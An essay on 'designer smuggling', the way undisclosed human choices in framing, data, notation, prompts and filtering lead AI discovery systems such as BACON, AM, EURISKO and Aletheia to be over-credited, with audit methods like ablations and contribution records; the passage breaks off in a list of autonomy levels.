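# Designer smuggling: how to tell whether an AI system made the discovery it is credited with

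## What designer smuggling is and where human choices enter

Since the 1970s, researchers have written computer programs that look for scientific laws, mathematical conjectures, proofs, drugs or materials, and they have credited some of these programs with discoveries. Designer smuggling occurs when people supply a decisive part of the answer through how they set up the system, run it or report its output, but the system gets the credit. The term doesn't imply bad faith, and often nobody notices it happening.

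In an invented example, a varnish maker records the drying time of 300 test batches along with twenty other measurements, from the thickness of the coat to the age of the brush. An engineer writes a program that searches for formulas linking drying time to the other columns. Before running it, she deletes seventeen columns she thinks are irrelevant, leaving thickness, humidity and air speed. The program returns a short formula that fits all 300 batches and later fits new ones. The company announces that its program has discovered the law of drying. The formula is right, and the program did find it in the data it received. But the engineer had already chosen the right three columns, out of 1,140 possible sets of three.

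"Designer smuggling" is a descriptive label for this, not an established term. A workable definition is that a human choice counts as smuggling if it carried information about the answer, nobody disclosed it, and the system fails without it. The engineer's deletion carried information, since picking one set of columns out of 1,140 supplies about ten bits, as much as the correct answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Only a rerun with the seventeen columns restored can show whether the program needed that help. If the same formula appears, the deletion only saved computing time, but if the program returns a complicated formula that includes the age of the brush, the deletion was part of the discovery. Such a rerun, with one ingredient removed or replaced, is called an ablation. If the company had announced that its program found the formula after an engineer chose the three variables, it would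 have been making a smaller claim, but not hiding anything.

Even if the engineer didn't know the answer, her choice could carry information about it. She may have had a hunch from her training. Or she may have tried different deletions until the program succeeded, in which case she used its failures to find the right columns. Statisticians call a closely related problem forking paths.

None of this is fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. The engineer believes the announcement and may not remember the deletion as a decision. Deleting the column also differs from ordinary engineering, though that distinction is harder to draw. Every program needs someone to write it, fix its bugs and buy the computer. A rough test is whether the choice would have helped as much if the answer had been different. A faster processor would have helped whatever the law of drying turned out to be, while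 deleting the brush column helps only if the age of the brush is irrelevant.

An audit starts from an autonomy claim, the claim that the system, and not its makers or users, did a named part of the work, and it checks only that part. It does not require the system to have done everything, a standard no human discoverer would meet either, since every scientist inherits methods, data and notation from others. If the varnish company claims only that its program fitted a formula to three chosen variables, the claim stands.

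### True, new, important, and found by whom

A headline such as "AI discovers law of drying" combines four questions: whether the result is true, whether it is new, whether it matters, and who or what found it. Each needs its own evidence. Testing the formula on fresh batches of varnish can show whether it holds, but not whether a chemist already published it in 1950. Evidence that the formula is true and new still doesn't show what part the deleted columns played in finding it.

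For novelty, the opening chapter of *Computational Discovery of Scientific Knowledge* (2007), by the book's editors Džeroski and Todorovski and the computer scientist Pat Langley, requires that knowledge be new to the discoverer, given the observations and background knowledge available at the time. On that view, a program that rederives a known law has still made a discovery, which is why reconstructions of historical episodes can teach something about the process. For importance, the chapter cites the usual measure of scientific success, publication in the literature of the field. But a journal's referees mostly judge what a paper contains, and they seldom have the means to find out which parts a machine produced.

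Mathematics shows most clearly that a result can be verified without establishing who discovered it. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a finished formal proof. As Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, it either verifies a result or returns a detailed error trace within seconds. Suppose an AI system found the key lemma unaided in one project, while in another a mathematician typed the lemma into the prompt. Both projects can end with the same file, which the proof assistant will accept either way. A machine-checked proof therefore establishes that the theorem is true but contains no evidence about who found it, which is often the only question left to dispute.

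Bisht and colleagues are more generous about mathematics. They argue that current systems are not built for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences, but they do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, because feedback there is faster. In materials research, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and yields only a proxy for a material's stability, and an attempt to make the material can take months, whereas a proof assistant flags a system's errors at once. This is a good reason to expect more autonomy in mathematics, but it is not evidence that a system found a particular proof without help. Fast checking replaces only the human who weeds out errors. A human may still have chosen the problem, its formulation or the hints.

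A current example comes from work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system for mathematical discovery, describes subject experts who wanted an optimal point cloud (a set of points in space). They found that AlphaEvolve did better when they framed the task as a time-limited search that updated the starting points and the search function together than when they asked for the points directly. A computer can score the resulting points, but the score is the same whether the experts or the system thought of the reframing.

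### From the choice of problem to the reading of the output

In *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge* (1998), Langley, who wrote the law-finding program BACON in the 1970s, identified five steps at which developers or users can influence such programs. A journal version appeared as *The computational support of scientific discovery* (2000). Cheng's encyclopedia article *Scientific Discovery, Computational Models of* (2001) drew on Langley for a slightly finer list: formulating the problem, engineering the representation, selecting and organising the data, designing and redesigning the algorithm, running it, and filtering and interpreting the output.

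Earlier writers had criticised the kinds of intervention on this list, but Langley recommended them as the best way to use discovery software. Langley supported the advice with seven new results from the scientific literature and described the human role in each. Describing that role keeps the help from being smuggling. Cheng concluded that credit for discoveries seems to belong as much to the developer as to the system, although many of the discoveries would have been impossible without the system.

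Langley's list still describes modern systems well. King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a modern predictive model generally receives a human-defined problem, a fixed representation of inputs and outputs, training data that humans selected and an external measure of success. King is not sceptical of automation, having led the work on Adam, a laboratory robot that King regards as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Langley's list omits prompts and training on most of the published literature, which arrived with language models.

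The choice of problem comes before any software runs. Bisht and colleagues look at systems that have proposed a drug candidate for an eye disease and generated millions of candidate crystal structures, and find that people still specified the problem in each case. They also describe MatterGen, a model that generates inorganic materials with whatever property a user specifies. Someone who knows batteries has to decide whether that property should be conductivity, stability at the interfaces or ease of manufacture. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, call choosing the problem the "hard problem" of science and the optimisation that follows the "easy" one. Some choices of problem contain much more information than others. A mathematician who asks for a proof of a conjecture, instead of asking whether it is true, has already given the system an opinion about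 the answer. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026) discusses recent efforts to give machine-learning systems a part in setting the research agenda, so an auditor cannot assume that a person chose the problem.

Representation means the variables, concepts, operations and notation people use to present the problem to the system. Cheng judged its design especially critical to the success of discovery programs. Epstein goes further in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery*, writing that given the right representation, "discovery becomes nearly effortless." Battleday and Gershman illustrate this with AI Feynman, a program that recovers physical formulas from tables of numbers. For Newton's law of gravitation, the table has one column for the force and nine for the quantities that determine it: two masses, six position coordinates and the gravitational constant. The program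 must still reduce the variables, detect a symmetry and factor the expression. But the table already contains two ideas that Newton had to arrive at himself, that there is such a constant and that nothing else matters.

The selection of data can have the same effect. STAHLp, a program by Rose and Langley that models the discovery of oxygen, starts from two beliefs. The first, from the older chemistry, is that mercury consists of calx of mercury (its oxide) and phlogiston, a supposed inflammable substance. The second is that the calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas. The program derives a contradiction from these beliefs and repairs it by adding oxygen to the first. Battleday and Gershman object that eighteenth-century chemists had many other observations, often inconsistent ones. For instance, nitrous acid poured on mercury gave off coloured fumes, and some of the evidence on whether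 metals other than lead gained weight on heating was negative. They suggest that the program's conclusions might well have changed if such facts had been included. This is plausible, but they don't report rerunning the program to check, which an ablation could do.

Human choices are harder to see in scoring rules and algorithm settings, because these look like plain technique. Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, treats discovery as a search, which needs a starting point, operations that produce new candidates, a way to evaluate them and a criterion for stopping. A person can put knowledge of the answer into any of these. STAHLp, for example, was built to look for beliefs that fail to balance, whereas Lavoisier had to work out that one should account for everything, including air, before and after a reaction. AI Feynman is a borderline case, because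 its strategies rely on features that the formulas of known physics tend to share, which is information about physical laws in general. Using such information is engineering if the system's makers disclose it and the same settings work on many different laws, but adjusting a setting until one particular law comes out is smuggling.

With language models, people can also pass on information in ordinary sentences. They write prompts, and during a run they may steer the system by giving hints, correcting errors, restarting it or choosing between directions. Even a restart can pass on information, because a person who stops a run that is "going nowhere" has told the system something about where the answer is not. Some of the help is in the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, divides up the work and determines when to stop. In the AlphaEvolve study, the core team knew from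 experience which ways of posing a problem suited the system, and wrote this knowledge into the prompt of an assistant that helps users configure their experiments. A user of that assistant may type in only the problem and sincerely report having given no hints.

An auditor could read the rules and input of an early discovery program, but nobody can read everything a large language model was trained on. Contamination occurs when the answer, or a decisive part of it, reaches the model through training, a search during the run, or the prompt. The leaked material need not be a complete published solution. Bisht and colleagues point out that a language model can connect findings from two fields that do not cite each other. In that case, human authors supplied both findings, while the model may have supplied the connection. Bisht and colleagues also tested twelve leading models from four providers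 and found that the models' scientific hypotheses converged. Evaluators should therefore be cautious about treating agreement between two models as independent rediscovery, since both may have learned from the same literature.

After the run, someone decides which outputs to keep. If a system produces a thousand candidates and an expert recognises the right one, the expert's choice supplies up to ten bits of information, about as much as deleting the seventeen columns. Automatic checks can do part of this selection, and Cheng expected that later systems might filter the output of others by measures of novelty. But a proof assistant can verify that two hundred theorems are correct without determining which one deserves a paper.

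Finally, people turn an output into a claim by interpreting it. STAHLp's output contains a symbol that modern readers take for oxygen. The program manipulated the symbol correctly, but readers supplied most of its meaning from what they know about oxygen. Battleday and Gershman explain that most chemists on the European continent before Lavoisier believed that air did not enter into chemical combinations at all, so the symbol would have had no place in their scheme.

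Most of these choices leave some record behind, and an evaluator can test for each of them, usually by means of an ablation.

| Entry point | Trace it leaves | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Proposals, emails and lists of the problems people considered; the exact wording of the task | Give the system the full list, or the question in open form, and see what it chooses or concludes |
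| Representation | The list of variables and operations, with earlier drafts of it | Rerun with the discarded variables restored, or in a more neutral notation |
| Data | Raw files beside the cleaned ones; cleaning scripts; notes on exclusions | Rerun on the raw data, or on data that someone ignorant of the answer has cleaned |
| Scoring rule and algorithm settings | Version history of the code, with the dates of changes before the first success | Rerun with a generic scoring rule; try the same settings on problems with other answers |
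| Prompts and steering | Complete logs of prompts, human messages and restarts; the text built into the harness | Rerun from a bare statement of the problem, with a plain harness and no human messages |
| Training data and retrieval | The model's training cut-off date; search logs; earlier publications close to the answer | Search the older literature for the answer; rerun without retrieval, or with a model trained before the answer appeared |
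| Filtering | Stored outputs, run numbers and computing bills that reveal unreported runs | Count every attempt; apply a selection rule fixed in advance to the whole set of outputs |
| Interpretation | The raw output beside the published wording | Show the raw output to experts who do not know the claim, and ask them what it establishes |

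## What critics found in BACON, AM and EURISKO

Much of the criticism still useful to auditors concerns three early programs. BACON searched tables of numbers for scientific laws. AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford, started from simple ideas about sets and arrived at concepts in elementary number theory. Lenat then built EURISKO to invent new rules of thumb as well as new concepts. Critics asked how much of each result people had put into the program beforehand, and whether the published accounts gave enough detail to tell. Nobody disputed that Kepler's law holds or that prime numbers are worth knowing about.

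### BACON and Kepler's third law

Kepler's third law is that D³/P² is the same for every planet, where D is the planet's mean distance from the Sun and P is its period, the time it takes to go round once. BACON.1, the first version of the program, can find this law with three rules. If two columns of numbers increase together, it forms their ratio. If one increases while the other decreases, it forms their product. If a column stays constant, it reports a law.

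Here are modern values for the six planets that Kepler knew, with distances in multiples of the Earth's and periods in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
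| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P both increase from Mercury to Saturn, so the program divides one by the other and gets D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises while D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is constant, and the search ends after three steps.

Rounded to three decimal places, the values in the last column range from 0.998 to 1.001, so someone has to decide how much variation still counts as constant. That choice supplies little of the answer here, because the two previous columns vary by a factor of five, and almost any sensible margin would reject them and accept the last one.

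Langley and his colleagues gave BACON much more of the answer by supplying columns D and P. They chose two variables, both relevant, and left out the planets' brightness, size and orbital tilt. For column D, they supplied one clean distance from the Sun for each planet, which an astronomer on Earth cannot observe. The astronomer can record the direction of Mars on a given night, but the distance between the Earth and Mars changes constantly. To fill in column D, somebody first has to put the Sun in the middle and work out the size of each orbit by geometry.

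The same goes for the periods. The easiest interval to observe from the Earth is the time a planet takes to return to the same position relative to the Sun in the sky. It is 0.32 years for Mercury, 1.60 for Venus, 2.14 for Mars, 1.09 for Jupiter and 1.04 for Saturn, and the Earth has none. These numbers rise from Mercury to Mars and then fall, so neither the ratio rule nor the product rule applies to the table as a whole. Anyone can do this ablation by hand. When one column is replaced with another that astronomers knew just as well, BACON's three rules fail at the first step.

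Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made this objection in general form in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*. They argued that much work in artificial intelligence starts from representations that people have coded by hand, and so skips the process of turning raw material into something a mind can reason about. BACON was one of their main examples. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, whereas BACON was given neatly presented data. In their view, the program's makers had unintentionally used hindsight in presenting it that way.

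One defence is that BACON models only the reasoning, and that a separate program, a "representation module", could supply the columns. Chalmers and colleagues rejected this because they held that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle. How people represent a situation depends on what they are trying to do with it, and it changes as they work. An auditor doesn't need to settle whether such a module is possible, because BACON didn't have one and people supplied the columns.

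The makers of BACON had a theory of discovery to defend. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon argued that scientists solve problems by the same processes as everyone else, so discovery needs no theory of its own. This theory gains support if a program or an ordinary person can repeat a discovery from the conditions in which the original discoverer started. For *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Qin and Simon gave fourteen people the planetary distances and periods without saying where the numbers came from or what the variables meant, and taped them while they looked for a law. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close.

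This is good evidence that finding the formula from the two columns takes no knowledge of astronomy and no genius. But it doesn't answer the objection, since the students received the same two columns as BACON. If anything, it supports the critics' case, because a task that four of fourteen students can do in a laboratory is unlikely to have been the hard part of Kepler's work.

The argument that BACON started from the same kind of data as Kepler is stronger. Kepler had worked with periods and Sun-centred distances for more than twenty years before he found his third law in 1618, so for the last step he did start from something like BACON's table. The claim that BACON worked autonomously therefore mostly holds if it is limited to that step, from a finished table to a formula. Even then, Kepler had more to choose from than the program did, and he spent years on regular solids and musical harmonies.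 The wider claim, that BACON rediscovered the law from astronomical data, fails. *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* describes the project as an attempt to prove that a machine could make some of the most famous discoveries in history, and most readers would take that to mean the wider claim.

### How AM got from lists to prime numbers

With BACON, a reader can see everything that went in. AM was much larger, and its critics had trouble finding out what it contained.

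In *AM*, his doctoral thesis, Lenat (1976) described a program that starts with 115 concepts, such as sets, lists, equality, union and deletion. Lenat gave it no numbers and no notion of proof. Each concept is a data structure with about 25 slots, for things like its definition, examples, generalisations and estimated worth, and most slots start empty. About 250 heuristics (rules of thumb) guide the program as it fills the slots. It keeps an agenda of possible tasks, with the reasons for doing each. It takes the task with the best reasons, runs the heuristics that apply, and adds whatever new concepts and tasks they produce.

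One of the heuristics concerns predicates, which are tests that an object passes or fails. If ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a weaker version may be more interesting. Two structures picked at random are seldom equal, so AM soon had a task to weaken equality. In LISP, the language Lenat used, a definition of equal lists takes a few lines. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first elements are equal and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. Deleting the condition about first elements leaves a definition that fits any two lists of the same length.

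The next step led to numbers. Kenneth Haase, who had rebuilt much of AM at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reconstructed that step in detail in *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987). One of AM's starting concepts was an operation called CANONIZE. Given a strict test and a weaker one, it looks for a way to transform objects so that any two that pass the weaker test will then pass the strict one. With "equal" as the strict test and "same length" as the weaker one, CANONIZE replaced every element of a list with the symbol T, so (A B C) and (X Y Z) both became (T T T). AM now had a class of objects that differed only in how many Ts they contained, and Lenat named the class "Numbers".

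AM then moved into number theory. It got addition and multiplication by restricting operations on collections to numbers. One of its heuristics is to look at the inverse of any interesting function, and the inverse of multiplication gives the divisors of a number. Another is to look at the objects for which a function gives extreme values. The numbers with the fewest divisors are the primes, and the mathematician Ramanujan had studied those with unusually many. AM also proposed that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and it reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, after restricting addition to primes.

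Lenat acknowledged that AM found no mathematics on its own that was new to the world, though it did find several notions that were new to him. These are the best evidence in AM's favour, because a designer cannot knowingly plant what he has never heard of. Lenat wrote that the remaining concepts were mostly either already known or "real losers". In one of the losers, AM tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a set.

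The thesis also openly shows signs of selection. Its table of contents lists a summary of "a Good Run", a "Nice" trace and an "Unadulterated" one. An auditor today would ask how many runs there were, and how the good one differed from the others. The trace also matters for establishing how AM arrived at primes. Lenat used the rule about extreme values to explain how somebody might come to define them. Haase wrote that AM got there by a different rule, which fires when some members of one class also belong to another, as when some factorisations turned out to be pairs. Both routes make sense, and AM may have been able to take either, but only a record of the run can show which one it took.

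### The critique by Ritchie and Hanna

Ritchie and Hanna's "AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology" (1984) uses Lenat's program to criticize AI research as a whole. They argued that researchers built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas that made them work, which left others with nothing firm to build on. AM was an example, because its performance was impressive but its techniques were obscure. To show this, Ritchie and Hanna compared the thesis's general description of the program with its long appendix of heuristics and looked for inconsistencies, though they often had to guess what the code did.

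Lenat drafted a point-by-point reply in October 1982, before the critique appeared in print, and conceded most of the details. Ritchie and Hanna had asked, for example, where AM kept the rules that suggest new tasks, and how it used them. Lenat answered that they were in one big list, that AM ran all of them whenever the best task on the agenda fell below a certain priority, and that their place in the program had changed from month to month. The thesis listed some rules under headings that didn't match where the program stored them. It also omitted the opening condition from each printed rule, to avoid repeating the heading more than 240 times.

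Lenat also admitted that the number of rules depended on how one counted. Where the appendix printed three heuristics, the program often had a single large block of code that did the work of all three. By that count AM had about 150 rules, some of them very big. This matters for the autonomy claim because a reader who imagines 250 small, independent hints will conclude that the discoveries emerged from their interaction, whereas a big block of code may contain a whole chain of steps that its author arranged in advance. Lenat insisted that the agenda worked as the thesis described and that the complications were all in the rules, but the thesis credited the rules for the discoveries.

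Lenat's most revealing concession was about passages that Ritchie and Hanna had called obscure, including some where the thesis mentioned a "hack". He replied that these passages were central to how and why AM worked. AM had begun as a project in automatic programming, and much of its power came from writing tiny LISP programs and testing them. Lenat said that "hack" referred to knowledge about how to write such code, not to anything specific to mathematics or to the results. The critics had therefore found that the thesis was vaguest about the most important part of AM, but they had not found a planted answer.

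Lenat agreed with their moral about standards of reporting, and only wished they had picked somebody else's program to dissect.

### Lenat and Brown's explanation

Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, published directly after the critique in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence*. The thesis had presented the heuristics as AM's source of power. Lenat and Brown now gave a crucial role to the representation, and asked where the meaning of a machine's concepts "really resides".

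In *EURISKO*, Lenat explained that AM's basic actions were small changes to pieces of LISP code, such as removing an argument, swapping one function for another or composing two functions. Each piece of code defined a mathematical concept. Because LISP's inventor, John McCarthy, had based the language on mathematics, a small change to the code for one useful concept often produced the code for another. For example, removing one condition from the definition of "equal" produces "same length", the idea from which numbers develop.

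The evidence for this came when Lenat tried AM's method on heuristics, assuming it would work just as well and a program could discover new rules of thumb as AM had discovered primes. He applied the same kinds of change to heuristics written in LISP and got what he called "useless (often worse than useless) new rules". A heuristic in LISP is one long block of code, and a random edit usually breaks it. Lenat then designed a new language that splits each heuristic into dozens of small slots, such as those for its conditions and actions. In that language, small changes usually made sense again. Lenat acknowledged that people had engineered this fit between notation and subject, partly by design and partly by trial and error.

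This explanation is much better than the original one, but it also weakens the claim that AM made the discoveries. If the notation puts interesting concepts next to each other, whoever chose the notation made part of the discovery. In AM's case, the smuggling seems to have been unintentional. Lenat used LISP because people in artificial intelligence used LISP, and he took several years to see how much it had helped.

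The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a success for its interesting and novel behaviour but a failure of method, because nobody had done follow-up studies to explain its successes and failures. This is a little unfair to Lenat, whose thesis describes experiments in which he changed the numbers that rate each concept's worth, removed concepts and altered heuristics. AM withstood many kinds of "de-tuning", but a few key concepts, including equality, had a very large effect on what it did. These results fit the later explanation better than the earlier one. But Dietterich was right that the decisive experiment was missing, since nobody had kept AM's heuristics and rewritten its mathematics in a less suitable notation.

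### EURISKO and the fleet game

EURISKO used the new notation in eight fields, including number theory, the design of three-dimensional computer chips and the invention of heuristics. It became famous for its success in a branch of the role-playing game Traveller, in which players design fleets of spaceships within a budget and a long set of rules, and then fight each other. Lenat entered a national tournament with a fleet he had designed with EURISKO and won. The organisers changed the rules a week before the next year's contest, and Lenat and EURISKO won again with a new fleet, as Alex_Altair, Dixon-Luinenburg and cubefox recount in a wiki entry on the program. The organisers then told Lenat they would cancel the event if he came back, and he agreed to stay away.

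The tournament was a fair test of the fleets, but it did not test who had designed them. Strangers chose the rules, opponents did their best to win, and nobody could adjust the scoring afterwards. However, Lenat had coded the game's rules and concepts into EURISKO. He left it running at night, looked at the results in the morning, and occasionally removed errors or heuristics that seemed unpromising. He estimated that he deserved about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent, and that neither could have won alone.

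It was honest of Lenat to say so, and few people since have put a figure on their own share. But it's hard to say what the figure measures. If neither Lenat nor EURISKO could have won alone, an auditor who tested the figure by removing each in turn would find that either removal loses the tournament, so each would appear to deserve all the credit. Percentages make sense only when contributions add up, and here each depended on the other. A list of who decided what would have been more useful. It could have shown whether EURISKO proposed the winning type of ship or Lenat spotted it among a night's proposals, how many heuristics he deleted, and what they had in common.

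The second win is somewhat better evidence of the program's contribution. A week is a short time to redesign a fleet, so some of what EURISKO had learned probably carried over to the new rules. But Lenat had also had a year to learn the game, and nobody entered a fleet he had designed without the program.

EURISKO could have recorded some of the missing information. Each of its concepts had slots for its creator and its time of creation. An example entry that Lenat printed lists "D. Lenat" as the creator and 12:01 p.m. on 4 April 1979 as the time. The slots were meant to let the program look for patterns in what a particular person had entered. An auditor could use them to separate the heuristics that Lenat typed in from those that EURISKO generated, and then to see which ones contributed to the winning fleets.

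### Haase's attempt to rebuild AM

A description of a program that contains everything important should let someone else build a program that does the same things. Haase tested AM this way with a program called CYRANO. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986), a memo, reported that a first prototype had duplicated about half of AM's reported performance.

Reproducing half of AM's discoveries is an ambiguous result. A second programmer got many of them from a second program, which rules out the most hostile reading, that they were an artefact of Lenat's storytelling. But this doesn't explain why the other half was missing. The published account may have left out something essential, Lenat may have helped the original along during its runs, or the prototype may simply have been unfinished. The rebuild also wasn't fully independent, because Haase drew not only on the written reports but also on conversations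 with Lenat and some hours with EURISKO itself at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

Rebuilding AM was more informative than the score, because Haase had to work out what each part of the program was for. Haase thought Lenat and Brown were right about the notation, but that their explanation was incomplete. Multiplication was one syntactic step from AM's starting point, and the divisors of a number were five steps away. An exhaustive search would eventually have found both. Haase was impressed that AM created new concepts, such as numbers and primes, and then used them as the vocabulary for its next round of search. These concepts gave AM a reason to look at multiplication instead of the many other things that were equally close.

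The CANONIZE operation undermines AM's claim to credit for its best idea. Haase found that AM used it only once, to get from collections to numbers. CANONIZE's description is general, but its code could recognise only a handful of relations, those that come from simple changes to a list, such as reordering, adding or deleting elements. It could do nothing with the numbers it produced, because they were made of identical Ts and had no structure left for it to recognise. Haase treated this as a design fault that helped to explain why AM ran out of discoveries.

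An auditor should treat CANONIZE as a warning sign. It was in AM from the start and worked once, at the step on which all the later number theory depended. It does badly on the rough test of whether a choice would have helped as much if the answer had been different. This doesn't show that Lenat built it to produce numbers. Mathematicians often look for a standard representative of each class of equivalent objects, and Lenat may have included the operation for that general reason. To find out, one would need to know whether he added or changed it after earlier versions of AM had failed to reach numbers.

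### Four checks that an auditor can reuse

The first place to look for such evidence is the code, which is now available for AM and EURISKO. In the thesis, Lenat told readers where the program was stored and invited them to "steal" it, but in later decades he said he had kept no copy. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that after Lenat's death in 2023, enthusiasts found the files of both programs in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system. One of them has since run EURISKO with almost no changes. Given Lenat's 250 heuristics and 150 blocks of code, an evaluator comparing a paper with its code should count the components in each and log how often each component fires during a successful run. The evaluator should closely read any part that fires once, just before the result, and check its revision history.

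A rebuild works best when the second team has only the published description. If the team has to ask the original authors a question, it should write down the question and the answer, because each answer is something the description left out. Some answers will concern file formats, but others will turn out to be the idea that made the system work. Haase's conversations with Lenat would have been more useful to later auditors if they had come with a list of such questions and answers.

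Testing a system in a new domain shows how much of its success depended on preparation for the old one, but only if someone records the new preparation. When Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive there as before. It found a geometrical use for Goldbach's conjecture: any angle up to 180° is within a degree of the sum of two angles that each measure 0°, 1° or a prime number of degrees. But plane geometry is close to number theory, and the same LISP notation worked for both. Moving to heuristics was a harder test, and the method failed there until Lenat designed a new language. EURISKO also needed many new concepts and starting heuristics for every field, as Alex_Altair and colleagues note. An evaluator should therefore freeze the system, choose a subject its makers did not have in mind, and record every concept, rule and hour of work that people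 add before it succeeds.

The remaining check is how easy the notation made the discovery. An auditor can count the steps from the starting point to the answer, as Haase did for multiplication and as anyone can do for BACON's three, then run a program without heuristics that tries every combination in the same notation up to that number of steps. If the answer isn't on the program's list, the discovery system did some real searching. If it is, the system's contribution depends on the length of the list. A person would spot Kepler's law at once among twenty formulas, so the system would have added very little to the notation. If the list has twenty million, picking out the right formula is most of the work, and the auditor has to find out whether the system or its user picked it.

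## Stating exactly what the system is said to have done alone

An auditor needs a specific claim to test, and headlines seldom provide one. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, a news article about Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, lists "a math paper written entirely by the AI" among the highlights. This could mean that Aletheia chose the problem, found the proof, checked it and wrote it up, or that it did only some of these things.

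The paper calculates eigenweights, numbers that appear in a formula from arithmetic geometry. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe its origin in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. Tony Feng, who also co-led the Aletheia project, had worked out some eigenweights with two other mathematicians, but they didn't know how to get all of them. People then asked Aletheia for the eigenweights of one family of groups and, when it succeeded, for those of two more. It solved every case, using techniques from a field that Feng and his collaborators did not know. The headline can be divided by stage into six claims, three of which are false.

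| Stage | Claim | What the published account supports |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Aletheia decided that eigenweights were worth calculating | False. The question came from earlier human research |
| Steering | Nobody directed the work between the start and the answer | Mostly true. People chose the order of the cases, but the account mentions no hints |
| Finding the answer | Aletheia found the formulas and the proofs | True |
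| Checking | Aletheia established that the proofs were right | Partly true. A verifier inside Aletheia approved them, but a human author answers for them |
| Selection | Nobody picked this success out of many attempts | False. It grew out of a wider test in which most problems saw no progress |
| Writing | Aletheia wrote the paper | False. People wrote the final text, on the principle that only people can be accountable for a paper |

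What remains is still a strong claim: given three questions, Aletheia produced all the mathematical content of a research paper.

A good claim about what a system did alone states what it was given, what it did and what help it did not receive. "Given the three questions and access to the web, Aletheia found the formulas and proofs, and nobody suggested a method" would be false if the log showed that someone had suggested even one method. "Aletheia worked autonomously" is much harder to refute, because defenders of the claim can call the suggestion inessential. Even a count can depend on definitions. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia autonomously solved four open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their list has five, and elsewhere they class one of these as a rediscovery of a published result.

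Some papers already separate most of what the AI did from what people did. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as "fully resolved autonomously by AI", and its appendix shows that "autonomously" describes the proof, not the whole project. The AI system Aristotle supplied a machine-checked proof. A person then wrote a readable version, using ChatGPT for a large fraction of the words, and checked everything by hand.

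### The contribution record

A contribution record is a table that lists each decision in a project, who made it, when, and what it revealed about the answer. Here is one that the varnish company might have kept.

| Date | Decision | Who made it | What it revealed about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Ask what determines drying time | Sales manager, after complaints | Nothing about the formula |
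| 5 March | Record twenty other measurements for each batch | Laboratory technician | The relevant quantities are probably among the twenty |
| 9 March | Stop the first run, on all twenty columns, after six hours | Engineer | This search was too wide |
| 10 March | Delete seventeen columns | Engineer* | Which three columns matter, or about ten bits |
| 10 March | Allow only products and powers in formulas | Engineer, after reading the output of the first run | The general shape of the law |
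| 11 March | Propose the formula | Program | Nothing from people |
| 20 March | Test the formula on new batches | Technician | Nothing, since the formula was already fixed |
| 2 April | Call the formula "the law of drying" | Press office | Nothing, but it widened the claim |

The dates matter as much as the names because they show that the engineer made the deletion on 10 March in response to a failed run. Without them, it would look like tidying up before the work began. The asterisk marks an entry that was reconstructed later, in this case because the engineer only remembered the deletion when the auditor asked. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, use an asterisk in a similar way, to separate what a paper discloses from what they inferred.

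People should fill in the record as they work, and include decisions that led nowhere. The record should also cover the work people do to support the run. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review of AI systems that carry out physical experiments, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) list building the apparatus, developing protocols, intervening during the run, curating data and confirming results by hand. They warn that a laboratory that reports only its hours of unattended operation can conceal all of this work. King would also attach a machine-readable record to every scientific claim, with the evidence, the experiments, the reasons for choosing them and the separate contributions of people and machines.

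A record of a long project would be useless if it had an entry for every message. Tian and Narayanan suggest describing substantial components instead, such as a lemma, a construction or a counterexample. A short lemma deserves a prominent entry if it removed the main obstacle. If people and a model have exchanged ideas for weeks and nobody can separate the components, Tian and Narayanan recommend describing the roles each played in the whole paper.

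They advise against percentages, partly because contributions can depend on each other, as Lenat's and EURISKO's did. The figure would also depend on whether contributions were measured by hours, words, proof steps or originality. They record the origin of an argument separately from its verification, so a model is still credited with its lemma after a mathematician has checked it.

### Levels and profiles

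Many people want something shorter than a table, and several groups have proposed scales. King's has six levels, which measure how much people intervene:

- **Level 0:** AI is an ordinary computing tool.
- **Level 1:** The system does one bounded task, such as analysing a set of data.
- **Level 2:** It combines several tasks, but people repeatedly select, approve or pass on its results.
- **Level 3:** It chooses experiments, runs them and updates its model, within a question and a range of experiments that people have fixed.
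- **Level 4:** It formulates subsidiary questions and pursues them within a broad field that people have defined.
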